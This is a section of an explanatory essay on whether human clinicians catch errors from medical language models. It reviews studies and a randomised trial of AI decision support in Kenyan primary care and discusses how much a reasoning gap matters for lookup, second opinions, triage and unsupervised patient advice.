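### Whether anyone catches the error

Having a person make the final decision is the usual answer to worries about wrong advice, but how much protection this gives depends on the person.

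In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain written medical scenarios. They asked participants what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever methods they normally would.

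| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

Bean and colleagues found that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The chatbot users often left out details the model needed, and when a model did mention the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

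The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain may describe it more fully or less clearly. But the result is strong evidence that a model's test score does not measure the quality of the help people will get from it.

#### Doctors who see good advice and do not use it

Doctors should be better at judging advice, and the NOHARM team tested this in a randomised study of 101 American physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two using ordinary references, two using GPT-5.4 and two using any resource they liked. The team marked the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

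Doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with ordinary references, but their plans still scored lower than those many AI systems wrote alone. They often left out valuable recommendations from the model, though they also added useful actions it had missed. The team estimated that a plan combining the doctor's and the model's contributions would have scored higher than either alone. The median conversation with the model was one message long.

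The models may have outscored the doctors partly because their answers were more thorough. The marking rewards answers that cover many appropriate actions, and a busy doctor may not write down every obvious step. Still, the study shows that doctors don't reliably remove the bad advice and keep the good.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visit records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model had commented on clinicians' notes between July and September 2024. Physicians judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the harmful recommendation appeared in the final record.

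These figures fit the last part of the formula. Harmful advice occurred in 7.8% of visits and reached the record 58% of the time, or in 4.6% of all visits. The clinicians may have planned some of those actions before they saw the advice, in which case the advice did not cause them. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk in their original notes in 118 visits (8.0%). By a simple count, it removed more risks than it added, but the counts do not measure severity.

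#### The Nairobi clinics

The best evidence about real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that reads the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and, for a serious one, a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

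Penda gave the tool to about half of its officers and compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The approximate error rates below follow from two figures in the paper, the relative fall in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one.

| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | Visits per error prevented | Visits with an error, without and with the tool |
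|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28%, 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35%, 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35%, 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57%, 49% |

For example, preventing one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% relative reduction, the original rate was about 35%.

Even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The right standard for judging a model in such a clinic is whether it corrects more errors than it introduces, so a tool that makes mistakes can still help. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

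The officers also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The effect on errors grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool, so the model alone does not explain the result.

Seven OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper. The tool used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI also selected the physician raters. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits the room for bias, but they judged only the notes. A tool that prompts an officer to write more will improve the notes even if the patient gets the same care, which may be why the largest gain was in the history.

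In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Having a second doctor see the same patient avoids the problem with notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two Nigerian clinics. On-site physicians examined the patients and compared care plans from before and after AI feedback, without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

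#### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

Penda's clinics then hosted a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

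Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool and the adjusted odds were lower, the trial is not good evidence of either benefit or harm. The investigators conclude that the tool was safe and any benefit is probably modest.

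*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026) reports that the officers' decisions improved. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans, with similar numbers of hospital admissions and deaths in the two groups. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate.

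Better decisions may have failed to change outcomes because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose the tool prevents seven treatment errors in every 100 visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 50 of those errors leads to treatment failure. The failure rate would fall from 2.00% to 1.86%. A trial would need about 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

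Most of the benefit could also go to a few patients. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician describes referring a child to a specialist because of the tool. Without it, she says, the child would "have just gone home". An average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers can hide such cases, although a single story can't show how common they are.

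The trial may also understate what current models can do, because it tested GPT-4o from 2024. Penda had chosen that model for the earlier study because it was fast, and decided that reasoning models' better answers were not worth the delay. An alert is little use once the officer has explained the treatment to the patient. A clinic's choice of model may therefore depend as much on speed as on test scores.

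### Which uses a reasoning gap would affect most

Whether brittle reasoning is a barrier to using a model safely in medicine seems to depend on the model's role. Thapa and colleagues call it a critical barrier, and both their tests and the later ones with altered questions do show brittleness. But the Kenyan trial found no sign of harm with GPT-4o, which loses a great deal of accuracy on altered questions, when it worked in the background and clinicians made the decisions.

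*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a review, makes the narrower claim that language models are not yet safe for autonomous decision support. This is easier to defend because nobody is there to catch a model's mistakes when it acts alone.

Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence to claim" that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes. The Kenyan trial supports her, since it was a randomised test in thousands of patients and found no significant improvement. This does not show that the systems cause harm, and a hospital may still want a tool that saves time or improves decisions without a measurable effect on health.

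Adam Rodman sees OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials, and does not think anyone expects a reference work to affect patient outcomes by itself. That standard is reasonable for a textbook, which leaves the doctor to apply the information, but less so for an assistant that reads a description of a particular patient and recommends a treatment. Even an assistant used only as a reference can do harm if it gives the wrong dose.

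The table applies the three conditions for harm to four common uses. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far, not a measurement.

| Use | Inference the model must do | Who might catch an error | Likely effect of a reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Little | A doctor who can open the source | Small |
| Second opinion | A lot, often on an unusual case | A doctor who is already unsure | Moderate to large |
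| Triage | Some, from very little information | A nurse or doctor with little time, or nobody | Large |
| Unsupervised advice | A lot, including what to ask | A patient without training | Largest |

When a doctor looks up a fact, such as the usual dose of nitrofurantoin, missing knowledge and poor retrieval matter more than weak reasoning. The doctor can check the answer in a minute if the tool links to the right guideline. The risk grows if the question leaves out something important, such as the patient's poor kidney function, because the tool can then answer the question correctly and still be wrong for that patient.

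A second opinion is different because doctors ask for one when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern. In these cases, a model that follows familiar cues is most likely to be wrong, and the doctor is least able to notice the error. A confident answer that agrees with the doctor's first guess may do more harm than no answer. Asking the model what else could explain the findings is probably safer than asking whether the guess is right, because the doctor can then judge the alternatives. The NOHARM results also support this approach, since they suggest that omissions are the main danger.

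Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that following every one of OpenEvidence's recommendations for every patient would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources. NOHARM would not fully measure this problem, because its raters considered only medical harm, not cost. A developer who trained a model only to avoid omissions could end up with one that recommends every test.

In triage, the model has to recognise danger from a few words, and the serious error is sending home someone who needs urgent care. Even when Bean and colleagues gave models the complete scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, although they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Knowing what might be wrong is evidently not enough to decide how quickly the patient needs help. That decision requires weighing how likely and how dangerous each possibility is, and script concordance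 tests come closer to measuring this than ordinary examination questions do.

A reasoning gap would matter most when patients act on a model's advice without a clinician seeing it, because the model must work out what they have left out and ask for it. But closing the gap would solve only part of the problem. In Bean and colleagues' study, people using the models named a relevant condition about a third as often as the models did alone, so most of the loss in accuracy came from the exchange between person and model. Developers could reduce this loss by training the model to ask about missing symptoms and to end with one clear instruction, but they would need to test it with people to find out whether this worked.
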